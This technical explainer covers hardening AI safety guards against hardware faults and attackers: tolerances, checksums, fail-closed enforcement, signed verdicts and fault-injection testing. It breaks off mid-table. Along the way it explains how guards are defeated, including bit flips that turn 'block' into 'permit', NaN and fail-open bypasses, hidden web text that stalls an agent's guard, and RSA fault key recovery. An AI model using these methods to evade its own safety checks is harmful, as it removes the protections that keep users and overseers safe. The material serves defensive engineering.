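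To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. *SpareTrain* uses this second computation to check the first, so the check adds almost no extra work. This could help operators who fine-tune their own guards. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines did about as well as normal ones, but one machine produced a model that got every question wrong on one of the tests.

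### Why healthy copies give different scores

Exact comparison works for rule checkers but often fails for language models, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. For example, BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip adds 1 to 256 twice, it rounds back to 256 each time, but if it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258.

Requests that arrive together affect this order. A serving engine groups waiting requests into batches to use the GPU efficiently, and the GPU may divide up long sums differently depending on the batch size, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. The resulting small differences then spread through the layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the other requests can also affect which weights process a token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

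The arithmetic can still be repeatable. Khosla repeated 44 test calculations on one GPU, and each gave identical bits every time. An operator can therefore often run the same batch on an identical chip with the same software and compare the results exactly.

Another option is batch-invariant routines, which keep the order of additions the same regardless of the other requests in the batch. According to *DiFR*, these allow exact comparison only when the model, software and type of chip are fixed. Using 32-bit numbers for sensitive steps reduces the differences but doesn't guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

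In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results vary on healthy hardware. They ran prompts 50 times alongside different requests, in batches of 2 to 16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. For the ten most likely tokens at each step, they recorded the difference between each token's highest and lowest probability. This difference was below 0.01 percentage points for about 90% of the tokens, but it reached 5 points for roughly 1%.

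The variation was similar across all four main models and four chips, and it increased with batch size. It was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and tiny near 0 and 1. Most of the guard's scores for obvious cases should therefore be stable, but borderline scores can move by several points even without a hardware fault.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the function σ, which also produces a probe's score. If p = σ(z), a small change d in z changes p by about

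p(1 − p) × d.

When d is 0.2, a score p of 0.5 moves by 0.05, but a score of 0.99 moves by only 0.002. The underlying number z varies by a similar amount in both cases, so a tolerance is better set on z than on p.

### Setting a tolerance for the guard's score

An operator can set the tolerance in five steps:

1. Collect several hundred inputs, including harmful and borderline ones.
2. Run each input about 50 times on healthy hardware, in the batch sizes that the service uses. If the copies will run on different chips, include both types.
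3. Convert every score p to z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and find the difference between the highest and lowest z for each input.
4. Set the tolerance somewhat above the largest difference.
5. In service, raise an alarm whenever the two copies' values of z differ by more than the tolerance.

Suppose the largest difference is 0.2 and the operator chooses a tolerance of 0.3. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, three pairs of scores would give these results:

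| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Difference in z | Fault alarm | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.21 | Yes | Both block |
| 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.20 | No | Different |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.33 | Yes | Different |

In the first row, comparing only the verdicts would miss a likely fault that could make the guard fail to block another input. In the second row, healthy copies disagree because the input is borderline. The operator should still withhold the reply or send it to a stronger guard, but doesn't need to replace any hardware.

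Comparing verdicts is simpler than comparing scores, and it is the only option if the guard returns just a word. It works across different chips and detects any error that changes one copy's answer to the current request. An operator who can see the scores should compare both, because the verdicts determine what to do with the reply and the scores help find defective hardware.

### Checks that tolerate small errors

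Language models can often absorb small errors, and some methods use this to reduce the overhead of protection. *ReaLM* adds checksum circuits to an accelerator but recomputes only when the errors, judged by their size and number, are likely to harm the model's output. The circuits add 1.42% to chip area and 1.79% to power use. *ReaLM* sets its limits for triggering recomputation so that accuracy falls by no more than 0.5% and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 0.3.

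*Not All Errors Are Equal* applies checksums only to selected layers. This prevents most of the accuracy loss from faults, with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer.

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses range restriction instead of checksums, pulling any value outside a layer's normal range back to the limit. It does this only for critical layers, those whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without first passing through a scaling step or activation function that might shrink a huge error.

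*FT2* finds each critical layer's normal range by recording its smallest and largest values while the model produces the first token of its reply. It then doubles these limits and applies them to the remaining tokens. It also replaces NaN with zero.

Sun and colleagues tested seven models with more than 11 million injected faults, one per run. *FT2* reduced the rate of wrong answers by an average of 92.92%. It slowed the models by 3.42% on average and 8.91% at worst. For the most vulnerable combination of model and task, the share of faults that caused wrong answers fell from 9.79% to 0.27%.

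These results don't transfer directly to a guard that answers in one word. Its first token may be the entire verdict, and *FT2* has no limits for that token and only corrects NaN there. Sun and colleagues found that faults during the first token rarely led to wrong answers, but this was partly because that token is often an unimportant word such as "the".

An operator can avoid this problem by measuring the limits in advance. When Sun and colleagues did so, the average rate of wrong answers was 0.204% instead of 0.25%. The measurements took up to 217.5 hours on one A100, but should take less time for a guard that produces only one token. The text used for the measurements must resemble what the guard handles in real use. In a test without faults, limits measured on unrelated text reduced the share of correct answers by 1 to 2 percentage points. The text should also include attack prompts,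 in case they produce unusual values that the guard needs to recognise them.

Like the small FlightLLM error detector, range restriction misses errors that look normal. It wouldn't notice a value that had wrongly become zero, and zeros made up half of the corrupted values in the simulation of a data-centre GPU. When range restriction finds a value outside the limits, the guard should raise an alarm and run again, because a clipped value is still wrong and repeated clipping in the same layer may be the first sign of a stuck bit.

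### Why task accuracy is too loose a standard

An accuracy loss of 0.5 percentage points can be serious for a guard. In the earlier test set of 10,000 inputs, a healthy guard missed 5 of the 100 harmful ones. The loss would add 50 wrong verdicts. If all 50 were harmful inputs that the guard let through, it would miss 55 of the 100.

This is the worst case, but a limit on accuracy alone doesn't rule it out. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some safety-critical applications may also need duplication, despite the overhead.

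Tolerating errors is also less useful for a guard. *ReaLM* tolerates errors to avoid unnecessary recomputation, but real errors are rare on healthy hardware, and an occasional extra run adds almost no compute. An operator should therefore make the checksum tolerance as strict as possible without causing too many false alarms. Injecting errors just below the tolerance would then show how far they move the guard's score and how many harmful inputs they cause it to miss.

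A guard that uses 8-bit integers, as the models in *ReaLM* do, can have a much stricter check. Khosla points out that integer checksums have no rounding errors, so they match exactly on healthy hardware. The tolerance can therefore be zero, and the check detects any single wrong number in the result, even if only its lowest bit is wrong.

Checking an integer version of the guard could suit the delivery robot, which has no second accelerator to run another copy. The manufacturer would need to check that converting the guard to integers doesn't make it miss dangerous plans more often. The nonlinear steps may still use floating-point numbers, and would need to be run a second time to check them.

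## Making sure a faulty guard blocks rather than permits

A checksum alarm or a disagreement between two copies of the guard protects users only if the enforcement point then withholds the reply. By default, some guard software can let a request continue when a guard fails to run, which engineers call *fail-open*. According to Mend's *error handling* page, the library it documents for adding guards to applications records the failure but stops the request only if developers turn on a strict setting, which makes it *fail-closed*.

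A fail-closed enforcement point releases output only if it has a valid, fresh and positive verdict from the guard. A verdict is valid if it has the right format and no check on the guard's memory or computation has raised an alarm. It is fresh if it belongs to the current request and arrives before a deadline, and positive if it explicitly permits the output. In every other case, including when no verdict arrives, the enforcement point blocks the output.

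Programmers can make blocking the default by setting the decision to "block" at the start of each request and changing it to "permit" in only one place in the code. They should also clear the memory that will hold the guard's verdict. Otherwise, if the guard crashes, the enforcement point may read a "permit" left over from the previous request. Blocking by default also helps when a developer adds a file download feature and forgets to connect it to the guard. As long as all output passes through the enforcement point, the file stays blocked because it has no verdict.

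### NaN at the threshold

A common way to write the final comparison is "block if the score exceeds 0.5, otherwise permit". This fails when the score is NaN, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The program finds that the score doesn't exceed 0.5, so it permits. Writing "permit only if the score is below 0.5, otherwise block" solves this problem, and a range check also catches impossible scores:

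| Score | Block if above 0.5 | Permit only if below 0.5 | Permit only if at least 0 and below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| 0.95 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| NaN | Permits | Blocks | Blocks |
| −3 | Permits | Permits | Blocks |

The range check doesn't catch a fault that drives a probe's sum wᵀψ + b to −∞, because σ turns that sum into a score of exactly 0, which looks normal. The guard should therefore return the sum as well as the score, and the enforcement point should block if the sum isn't finite.

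NaN can also disappear before the comparison. Suppose a guard splits a long reply into three pieces, scores them 0.1, NaN and 0.2, and reports the highest score. Python's built-in `max` returns 0.2, so even the correct comparison permits the reply. The program has to check each score for NaN before combining them. Some code replaces NaN with zero to keep later steps working, but the program shouldn't do this to the final score, because zero means "harmless".

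If a guard answers in words, the program reading the answer should permit only if the whole answer is exactly "safe". A program that blocks only when it finds "unsafe" will permit when the answer is empty or gibberish. Checking whether the answer contains "safe" also fails, because "unsafe" contains it too.

### Protecting the verdict from bit flips

Programs often store a decision as one bit, so a single bit flip turns "block" into "permit". Security engineers avoid this by using longer codes. For example, OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, defines true as 11100111001 and false as 00111010100 in its C file *hardened.h*. These values differ in eight bits. If true means "permit" and false means "block", a fault has to flip exactly those eight bits to turn "block" into "permit". The enforcement point blocks on every pattern except "permit".

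All zeros and all ones are invalid in this code. In *Reliability Solutions*, an MIT lecture on lessons from OpenTitan, Yan (2024) explains that attackers can fairly easily force a register to all zeros or all ones but find it hard to set a specific value.

Fox Crypto's *secure boolean functions* page describes a similar method that uses the 8-bit Hamming code from the earlier memory example. Flipping one, two or three bits of a valid word always produces an invalid word. Fox Crypto recommends detecting errors without correcting them. Correcting a word after three flips, as in that example, could turn "block" into "permit". The code also has 13 spare words, which an operator could use to record the reason a request failed, such as a timeout or a checksum alarm.

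The calling program still has to handle invalid values properly. *HardenedBool*, a data type for the Rust programming language, returns neither true nor false when its value is corrupted. A programmer who treats that third result as "no problem found" loses the protection.

A second comparison just before release can catch a fault that made the processor skip the first one. However, compilers remove code that seems unnecessary, including repeated comparisons. To prevent this, OpenTitan passes the value through a function that hides the first comparison's result from the compiler. The value has to go through this function before the first comparison, and the method works only with LLVM-based compilers. If the second comparison gives a different result, the processor runs an illegal instruction and stops. OpenTitan doesn't guarantee that the method works, so engineers need to inspect the compiled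 program.

A fault can also end a hash comparison before it has checked the whole hash. Yan shows a check that gives each of the hash's eight words its own constant and combines everything with exclusive-or. The result equals the success value only if the check has included all eight constants. But the result has 32 bits, so about one wrong hash in four billion would pass. An ordinary comparison of the full hash should run as well.

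These measures are most useful on the delivery robot, where an attacker can open the case and try repeatedly to induce a fault. In the chatbot company's data centre, a decision stays in memory so briefly that a natural fault will almost never hit it. A fail-open timeout or a badly written NaN comparison is far more likely to let harmful output through, so the company should fix those first.

In both systems, the accelerator should return the score and another processor should compare it with the threshold. If the accelerator did both, one stuck bit could corrupt the score and the comparison together. On the robot, the enforcement point can run on the small processor that already runs the rule checker.

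### Tying the verdict to the text

A correct "permit" is dangerous if it belongs to a different text. The operator can extend the earlier hash check to cover the prompt that the generator received as well as the reply:

1. The generator's host hashes the prompt it gives to the generator and sends the hash to the enforcement point with the reply.
2. The guard's host hashes the prompt and the reply separately, exactly as the guard reads them.
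3. It returns both hashes with the verdict, the request number and an expiry time.
4. The enforcement point hashes the reply it is about to release. It permits only if both pairs of hashes match, the request number is right and the verdict has not expired.

The prompt and reply need separate hashes because a prompt "ab" with a reply "c" and a prompt "a" with a reply "bc" give the same text when joined. Each hash also needs to cover exactly what the guard reads. If the guard reads only the first 8,000 tokens of a long reply, using a hash of the whole reply would allow text that the guard never read.

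The hashes detect accidental mix-ups, but an attacker who can insert messages between the machines can compute a matching hash for a false verdict. The guard's host can prevent this by adding a code that requires a secret key. When the same operator runs both machines, a message authentication code with a shared key is usually enough. With a digital signature, the host signs with a private key and others verify with a public key, so an auditor can check verdicts without being able to forge them.

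### How a faulty signature exposes the key

Signing verdicts introduces a private key that must stay secret, and one faulty signature can expose it. For example, a textbook RSA public key might be N = 55 and e = 3, where N is the product of two secret primes, 5 and 11. Anyone who learns the primes can calculate the private key. Real keys use primes too large for anyone to find from N alone.

Suppose the verdict, converted to a number, is 2. Its signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

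Signing software usually calculates the signature in two parts, one for each prime, which Boneh and colleagues say is four times faster. Here, the part for 5 is 3 and the part for 11 is 7. The software combines them as follows, where "mod 55" means the remainder after division by 55:

(11 × 3 + 45 × 7) mod 55 = 348 mod 55 = 18.

If a fault changes the 3 to 4, the result is

(11 × 4 + 45 × 7) mod 55 = 359 mod 55 = 29.

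The correct and faulty signatures differ by 11, one of the secret primes, because the formula multiplies any error in the first part by 11. With a larger error, the difference might be 22 or 33, but its greatest common divisor with 55 would still be 11. A computer can find the greatest common divisor quickly, even for very large numbers.

Boneh and colleagues describe an improvement by Arjen Lenstra that uses only the faulty signature and the message, so the attacker may not need the correct signature. In this example, 29³ mod 55 is 24, which differs from the message by 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 55 is again 11.

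This attack was theoretical when cryptographers first described it, but faults have since exposed real keys. *Open to a fault* (Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues, 2022) examined 2.7 billion signatures that web servers had sent over two university networks. Nearly 2,000 were invalid, and some of these revealed three private keys belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu. The researchers only watched the traffic and did not cause any faults. *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices* (Ryan, He and colleagues, 2023) found hundreds of exposed keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers.

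The main remedy is to verify each signature before sending it. Verifying the faulty signature gives 24 instead of 2, so the guard's host withholds it, and the enforcement point blocks because it receives no valid verdict. The host should use a separately stored copy of the public key for this check, because *Modulus Fault Attacks* describes faults in the modulus N that defeat several countermeasures.

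The choice of signature scheme also matters. Sullivan and colleagues note that RSA with PSS, a randomised form of padding, is provably secure against random faults. Another common scheme, ECDSA, is more vulnerable to faults in versions that derive their random-looking numbers from the key and the message.

The signing key should never be on the shared accelerator, where other programs might disturb the signing calculation or read the key. Signing takes little computation, so the guard's host or a separate security chip can do it. With either option, a wrong "permit" from the guard will still receive a valid signature.

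### Repeated queries to a guard without signatures

An attacker might also use faults to learn an unsigned guard's weights or threshold. In a linear probe, a fault that sets one weight wᵢ to zero changes the sum by wᵢψᵢ. If the attacker sees the score before and after the fault and knows the activation ψᵢ, they can find wᵢ by division. If the service reveals only "permit" or "block", the attacker can't see most of these changes because they don't move the score across the threshold.

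This calculation shows that a leak is possible but not how many queries or faults an attacker would need. The web and SSH studies don't provide an estimate either, because their attacks exploit exact mathematical relations in signatures. A learned guard has no such relation that would reveal all its weights from one wrong verdict. In their language-model fault studies, Chai and colleagues and Yamamoto and Matsuura counted wrong outputs and didn't try to recover weights. Research on smaller neural networks may give a better idea, but it wouldn't show how much a production guard reveals.

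Attackers also have easier options. In Lin, Yan and colleagues' attack, faults gave the attacker direct access to a model's weights in GPU memory. Even without faults, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly. If the verdict varies, the input is probably close to the threshold and therefore a good starting point for further attempts.

Repeating an input also gives an attacker more chances to benefit from a fault. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong "permit", an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The enforcement point can reduce this risk by storing the hashes of blocked inputs and refusing to check the same input again for a while. An attacker can get around this by changing one word, so the operator should also limit the number of blocked requests per account. Users should see the same message for every block, since an attacker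 could learn from a separate "guard error" message that a fault had worked.

### Blocking as a way to attack

If the guard fails closed, anyone who can cause faults can also cause outages, just by making the guard return nonsense or triggering the uncorrectable memory errors that force a GPU reset. Even without an attacker, failing closed makes the service less reliable. If the guard and the generator each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work at once only 99.8% of the time, and downtime in a 30-day month rises from about 43 minutes to 86.

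Attackers can make a guard block harmless requests without touching the hardware. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who inserts a short text into the template that a victim's software adds to every prompt. With full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, the attacker could use a text of about 30 characters to make it reject over 97% of harmless requests. Without access to the guard's weights, the attacker could get about 85% rejected when the text was at the start or end of the prompt.

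The same kind of attack blocked less than 16% of requests to GPT-4o. The attacker needs a way to change the victim's template, for example by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the victim to install a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing defences, which left the guard catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of safe ones in normal operation.

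*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes how attackers can alter harmless pictures so that guards reject valid requests containing them. It warns that frustrated users may then disable the guard, which would turn an outage into a safety failure. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) therefore treats a guard's refusals of harmless requests as a measure of availability.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, made guards slow instead of wrong. They put hidden text in a test shop's web pages that caused an agent's guard to reason at great length. They then gave the agent ten shopping tasks:

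| Condition | Tasks completed | Time per guard check | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then permit | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to say much about completion rates, but the individual actions are more informative. With the fail-open setting, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order after 10 of its 11 guard checks had timed out. With the fail-closed setting, 34 of 55 actions were blocked.

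Blocking is the better default for most guards, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether a faulty guard blocks or permits actions. An operator will notice 34 blocked actions and can retry them, while an unreviewed payment may be impossible to reverse.

In another test, one malicious document occupied a shared guard for more than 12 minutes, and other agents using the guard waited about two minutes. Giving each customer a separate queue would limit these delays. A guard that gives a short, fixed answer is also harder to slow down than one that reasons at length. One fine-tuned guard normally stopped after about 170 tokens, and the researchers could prolong its answers only by forcing it to continue past that point.

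### Choosing a fallback

*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) argues that failing open for ten minutes may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches accidentally exposed passwords, but not for a chat service used by children. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* similarly recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks but allows tone or formatting checks to fail open.

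A guard that fails open can look safer than it is, because brief outages barely raise its average miss rate. But an attacker who can cause or notice an outage can send all their harmful requests during it, and the guard will stop none of them.

Operators have several options between releasing everything and shutting down. The miss rates below assume the large and small guards from the earlier example.

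| Fallback | Harmful replies missed during the outage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Try again on another accelerator | 2%, as usual | Doesn't help if the same cause affects every accelerator |
| Smaller second guard | 5% | Needs separate hardware that can handle all the traffic |
| Restricted service | Few, if exact rules can check everything that remains | Most features stop working |
| Human review | Depends on the reviewers | Too slow for most traffic |
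| Block everything | None | Complete outage |

When a verdict is missing or invalid, the best first step is to retry, since many faults are transient. The enforcement point should not retry valid verdicts, because retrying a "block" would give a harmful request extra chances to pass. One retry is usually enough, and a server that repeatedly returns invalid verdicts should stop receiving requests.

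A second guard is the best fallback for the chatbot company because it keeps the service running and still stops most harmful replies. Human review isn't realistic at 20 verdicts a second, or 72,000 an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds for each verdict can review 120 an hour, so the company would need 600 reviewers working at once. For an agent that makes a few dozen payments an hour, one reviewer could be enough to check the payments, while the agent's other actions wait or go to the second guard.

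The delivery robot has to react too quickly for human review. The manufacturer can make each permission to move expire after a fraction of a second. If no new permission arrives, the small processor starts a simple, pretested manoeuvre, such as slowing down and pulling to the side of the pavement. The robot should stop on a road crossing only if continuing would be more dangerous.

During a long outage, customers and managers will press engineers to switch the guard off. The operator should decide beforehand who may switch it off and for which features, and require two people to approve it. The guard should also turn back on automatically after a set time, in case the engineers forget.

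## Testing the protection before release and in service

Before release, engineers can test the guard's protection by deliberately causing errors in a test copy of the system and counting how often harmful text gets out. Waiting for natural faults to show whether the protection works could take years. After release, engineers need to run regular tests to find chips that have begun to fail.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

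In a fault-injection campaign, engineers run the system many times with deliberate errors and compare the results with fault-free runs. For a guard, this takes six steps:

1. State the property that must hold, such as "when one fault occurs in the guard's accelerator, no text that the healthy guard would block reaches the user". This covers the guard, its checks and the enforcement point together, so a wrong verdict doesn't count as a failure if a checksum alarm stops the reply.
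2. List the fault types, using the threat model. The chatbot company would include transient errors in arithmetic, flipped bits in stored weights, and intermittent and stuck-at faults.
3. Choose the level at which to inject errors, anywhere from the chip's circuits up to the numbers in the model.
4. Run every test input without a fault and record the scores and verdicts.
5. For each fault, reset the system, inject the fault, run an input, remove the fault and compare the result with the fault-free one. Without the reset, a weight damaged in one run could spoil the next.
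6. Sort the outcomes and report missed blocks separately.

Engineers should also confirm that the injection tool actually introduces faults, because the protection will appear to work perfectly if it doesn't. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the widely used tool NVBitFI failed with a newer NVIDIA driver. The researchers wrote a small replacement and inspected the machine code to confirm that it altered the intended register.

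The outcome depends on both the guard's verdict and its checks:

| Guard's verdict | A check raises an alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unnecessary retry or block | Masked fault |
| Wrong "block" | False block, but the operator knows the cause | False block |
| Wrong "permit" | The enforcement point should withhold the reply | Missed block |
| None, because of a crash or timeout | The enforcement point should block | The enforcement point should block |

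The report should give missed blocks as a share of the runs with harmful inputs, not of all runs.

Some test runs need two faults. A Siemens white paper explains that engineers test a safety mechanism by injecting one fault to trigger it and another into the mechanism itself. To test a guard this way, they could corrupt a multiplication while forcing the checksum comparison to return "match", then check whether the second copy of the guard still catches the error.

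### Realism and speed

Radiation tests on real chips are the most realistic, but *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that they require a special facility and are hard to repeat. Circuit simulation can place a fault on any signal, but it requires the chip's design, which an accelerator's customers normally don't have.

Simulators of a GPU's registers and caches need less detail. However, Chai and colleagues note that these simulators mostly cover old GPUs, because makers keep newer designs secret, and that they are too slow for language models.

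NVBitFI injects faults at the level of GPU instructions. It modifies a program as it runs on a real GPU and doesn't need the source code (Tsai, Hari and colleagues, *NVBitFI*, 2021). *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists its four types of transient error: one flipped bit, two adjacent flipped bits, a random value and all zeros. The paper calls NVBitFI's built-in method for permanent faults simplistic and extends it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) had to build its own injector to study intermittent faults. *BitIR* (2026) injects faults into the intermediate code that compilers produce, so the same test can run on different makes of GPU.

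The fastest fault-injection tools, such as PyTorchFI, TensorFI, Ares and MRFI, change weights or activations directly in the model's software. They don't simulate errors in address calculations.

Using a faster method can also lead to wrong conclusions about protection. In *GPU Reliability Assessment*, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ordinary GPU programs with NVBitFI and with gpuFI-4, a simulator of the GPU's internal structure. The simulations took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 for NVBitFI. For 23 of the 55 pairs of programs, the two methods gave different results for which program was more vulnerable.

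Yang and colleagues then protected the programs with triple redundancy. Instruction-level tests with NVBitFI found no remaining silent errors, but tests in the simulator found some. Crashes also increased, enough that a protected program could fail more often overall than an unprotected one. An operator who tested a triplicated guard only at the instruction level could therefore overestimate its protection and underestimate its outages.

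*API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a modified mathematical library that performs each multiplication normally, then corrupts the result as a fault in a particular chip would. Using this method, the researchers simulated hundreds of thousands of faults within hours on an ordinary CPU.

Permanent faults are harder to simulate this way because their effect depends on which work the chip assigns to the damaged part. In an example from Omland and colleagues, a chip has 16 arithmetic arrays and each multiplication uses four, which allows 43,680 assignments. A program with ten multiplications has about 10^46. They suggest calculating a best and a worst case instead, and the worst case is more useful for a guard.

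| Level | Example | Realism | Speed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chip in a radiation beam | Proton beam | Highest | Normal speed, but scarce beam time | Anyone with access to a facility |
| Circuits | Simulation of the chip's logic | Very high | Slowest | Mainly chip makers |
| Registers and caches | gpuFI-4 | High for the GPUs it models | Very slow | Researchers, mostly for older GPUs |
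| GPU instructions | NVBitFI | Medium | Seconds to minutes per run for a language model | Operators with supported NVIDIA GPUs |
| Mathematical library | Omland and colleagues' method | Medium to high, depending on the chip model | Fast | Chip makers, or customers with their fault model |
| Weights and activations | PyTorchFI | Low | Close to normal speed | Any operator with the model's weights |

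Most operators should test mainly on weights and activations, then repeat a smaller set of tests at the instruction level. If the missed-block rates differ widely between the two, they should rely on the instruction-level result and ask the chip maker for circuit-level data.

### How many faults to inject

An 8-billion-weight guard in BF16 has 128 billion weight bits, so nobody can test them all. Engineers inject a random sample instead. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, give the usual formula for the sample size:

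n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(t²p(1 − p))),

where N is the number of possible faults, e the acceptable error margin, p the expected failure rate and t a constant that depends on the confidence level. When N is very large, this becomes

n = t²p(1 − p)/e².

Engineers who don't know the rate p in advance use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For 95% confidence, t is 1.96, so estimating the rate to within 1 percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.01² = 9,604 injections. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes 100 times as many.

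Chai and colleagues' main tests used 24,000 injections for each of six models and took about 800 GPU hours, or 20 seconds per injection. At that speed, 9,604 injections would take one GPU a little over two days. A guard larger than their models could take longer, although one that answers in a single word generates less text.

A margin of 1 percentage point is too wide if the missed-block rate is only 0.2%. For rare failures, engineers can instead calculate an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no missed block in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 3,000, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so zero missed blocks in 3,000 runs puts the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs. Every run counted needs a harmful input. If only 30 of the 3,000 runs had one, the upper limit would be almost 10%.

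Running one fault on 100 inputs doesn't count as 100 independent injections, because a fault that is harmless on one input will probably be harmless on most of the others. Engineers should draw a new fault for each run, or calculate the uncertainty from the number of different faults.

A sample of injected faults that is large enough to test the whole guard can be much too small to test its individual parts. Ruospo and colleagues studied ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 17 million possible stuck-at faults in its weights. At 99% confidence and a margin of error of 1 percentage point, they needed 16,625 injections for the whole network but 4.9 million to rate every bit position in every layer. Estimating in advance which bits matter reduced the 4.9 million to about 208,000. A campaign of 10,000 injections therefore can't support a claim that one layer of the guard is safe.

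Bires and colleagues reduce the sample further by considering the value that each fault corrupts. They group values that change by similar amounts when a given bit flips, then inject more faults into groups that are common or hard to predict. This took on average 44.9 times fewer injections for activations and 11.2 times fewer for weights than an earlier sampling method. They tested it on image models with single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers, so an operator should compare it with plain random sampling on the guard before relying on it.

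### Diagnostic coverage and ISO 26262

Diagnostic coverage is the share of possible random faults in a protected area that a safety mechanism detects. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, uses it to calculate two percentages. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's fault rate that comes from faults that cannot cause danger directly, because they are harmless or the protection handles them. Of the rate for those faults, the latent fault metric is the share from faults that would not stay hidden until another fault made them dangerous.

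Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics* lists the targets for both percentages, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits on dangerous failures:

| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% | 100 |
| C | 97% | 80% | 100 |
| D | 99% | 90% | 10 |

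Suppose an accelerator has 100 faults per billion hours, 40 harmless and 60 potentially dangerous. With 90% coverage, the protection detects 54 of the 60 and misses six. The single-point fault metric is then 94%, which is enough for level B but not for C. But six failures per billion hours is within the level D limit of ten, so an assessor should ask for both figures. The accelerator also shares that limit with the rest of the chip. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024), the accelerator's share, based on its area, is only 0.12 to 0.27 of the ten permitted failures.

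The limits are for road vehicles, but they are a useful comparison for the delivery robots. Five thousand robots running day and night accumulate about 44 million hours a year. The level D limit would allow one dangerous hardware failure in the fleet roughly every two years, and the limit for levels B and C would allow about four a year.

Nobody can measure such low rates by running the guard and waiting. Omland and colleagues separate the chance that a fault occurs from the chance that it then causes a failure. If the robot's accelerator has 1,000 faults per billion hours and 3,000 suitable fault injections cause no dangerous plan, the rate of dangerous failures is less than about one per billion hours. This bound is only as accurate as the estimated fault rate.

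A high coverage figure for one part of a system may not apply to another. Nabil, Saied and colleagues, in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, presented two tests at DVCon Europe in 2025. They ran the circuit under test on a hardware emulator and the rest of the system in software, which was 1,000 times faster than simulating everything. One test used a simple controller that exchanges data with other chips. They held each of 41 signals at 0 and at 1, a total of 82 faults, and measured how many the driver's checks detected:

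| Check | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 44.0% |
| Checksum on each transfer | 48.7% |
| Reading the data back | 65.0% |
| Timeout and checksum | 91.4% |
| Timeout and reading back | 96.3% |

The combinations do well because a timeout detects a controller that hangs, while the other checks detect wrong data. For the same reason, a guard needs both a deadline and a check on its results.

The other test used NVDLA, the NVIDIA accelerator design, running an image classifier. Its safety mechanism compared the classifier's answers with stored correct ones. Nabil and colleagues report a detection rate of 10% for single faults. They also report that single faults reduced accuracy by 10%, so the two figures may describe the same measurement. With 32 faults at once, accuracy fell by 95%. The 96.3% is therefore not evidence about an AI accelerator, and comparing final answers may miss most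 single faults.

Coverage figures need error margins. *Whose Fault Is It?* analyses a random sample of faults and reports each ISO 26262 metric with its margin of error. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, engineers would need to inject 299 randomly chosen faults and detect every one. They should sample each part of the chip in proportion to its fault rate, or an easily protected part could dominate the result.

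### Rating attacks by effort

Random injection is a good model of natural faults, such as those caused by cosmic particles, but a poor test of protection against attackers. Suppose that flipping any one of 100 bits among the guard's 128 billion weight bits would make it permit everything. The chance that 10,000 random injections hit any of those 100 bits is about 1 in 128,000, so the campaign would almost certainly find no missed blocks, even though an attacker who can choose which bit to flip could disable the guard with a single flip.

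A check can also detect every single-bit error in a test and still miss other kinds of error. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, one checksum method detected all 20 single-bit errors but none of the ten errors that the researchers constructed to cancel out in the checksum.

Security evaluators therefore estimate how much effort an attack takes. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a European certification document, rates attacks by five main factors:

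| Factor | Question for a guard |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long did the testers need to make the guard miss a block? |
| Expertise | Could a competent programmer do it, or did it take several specialists? |
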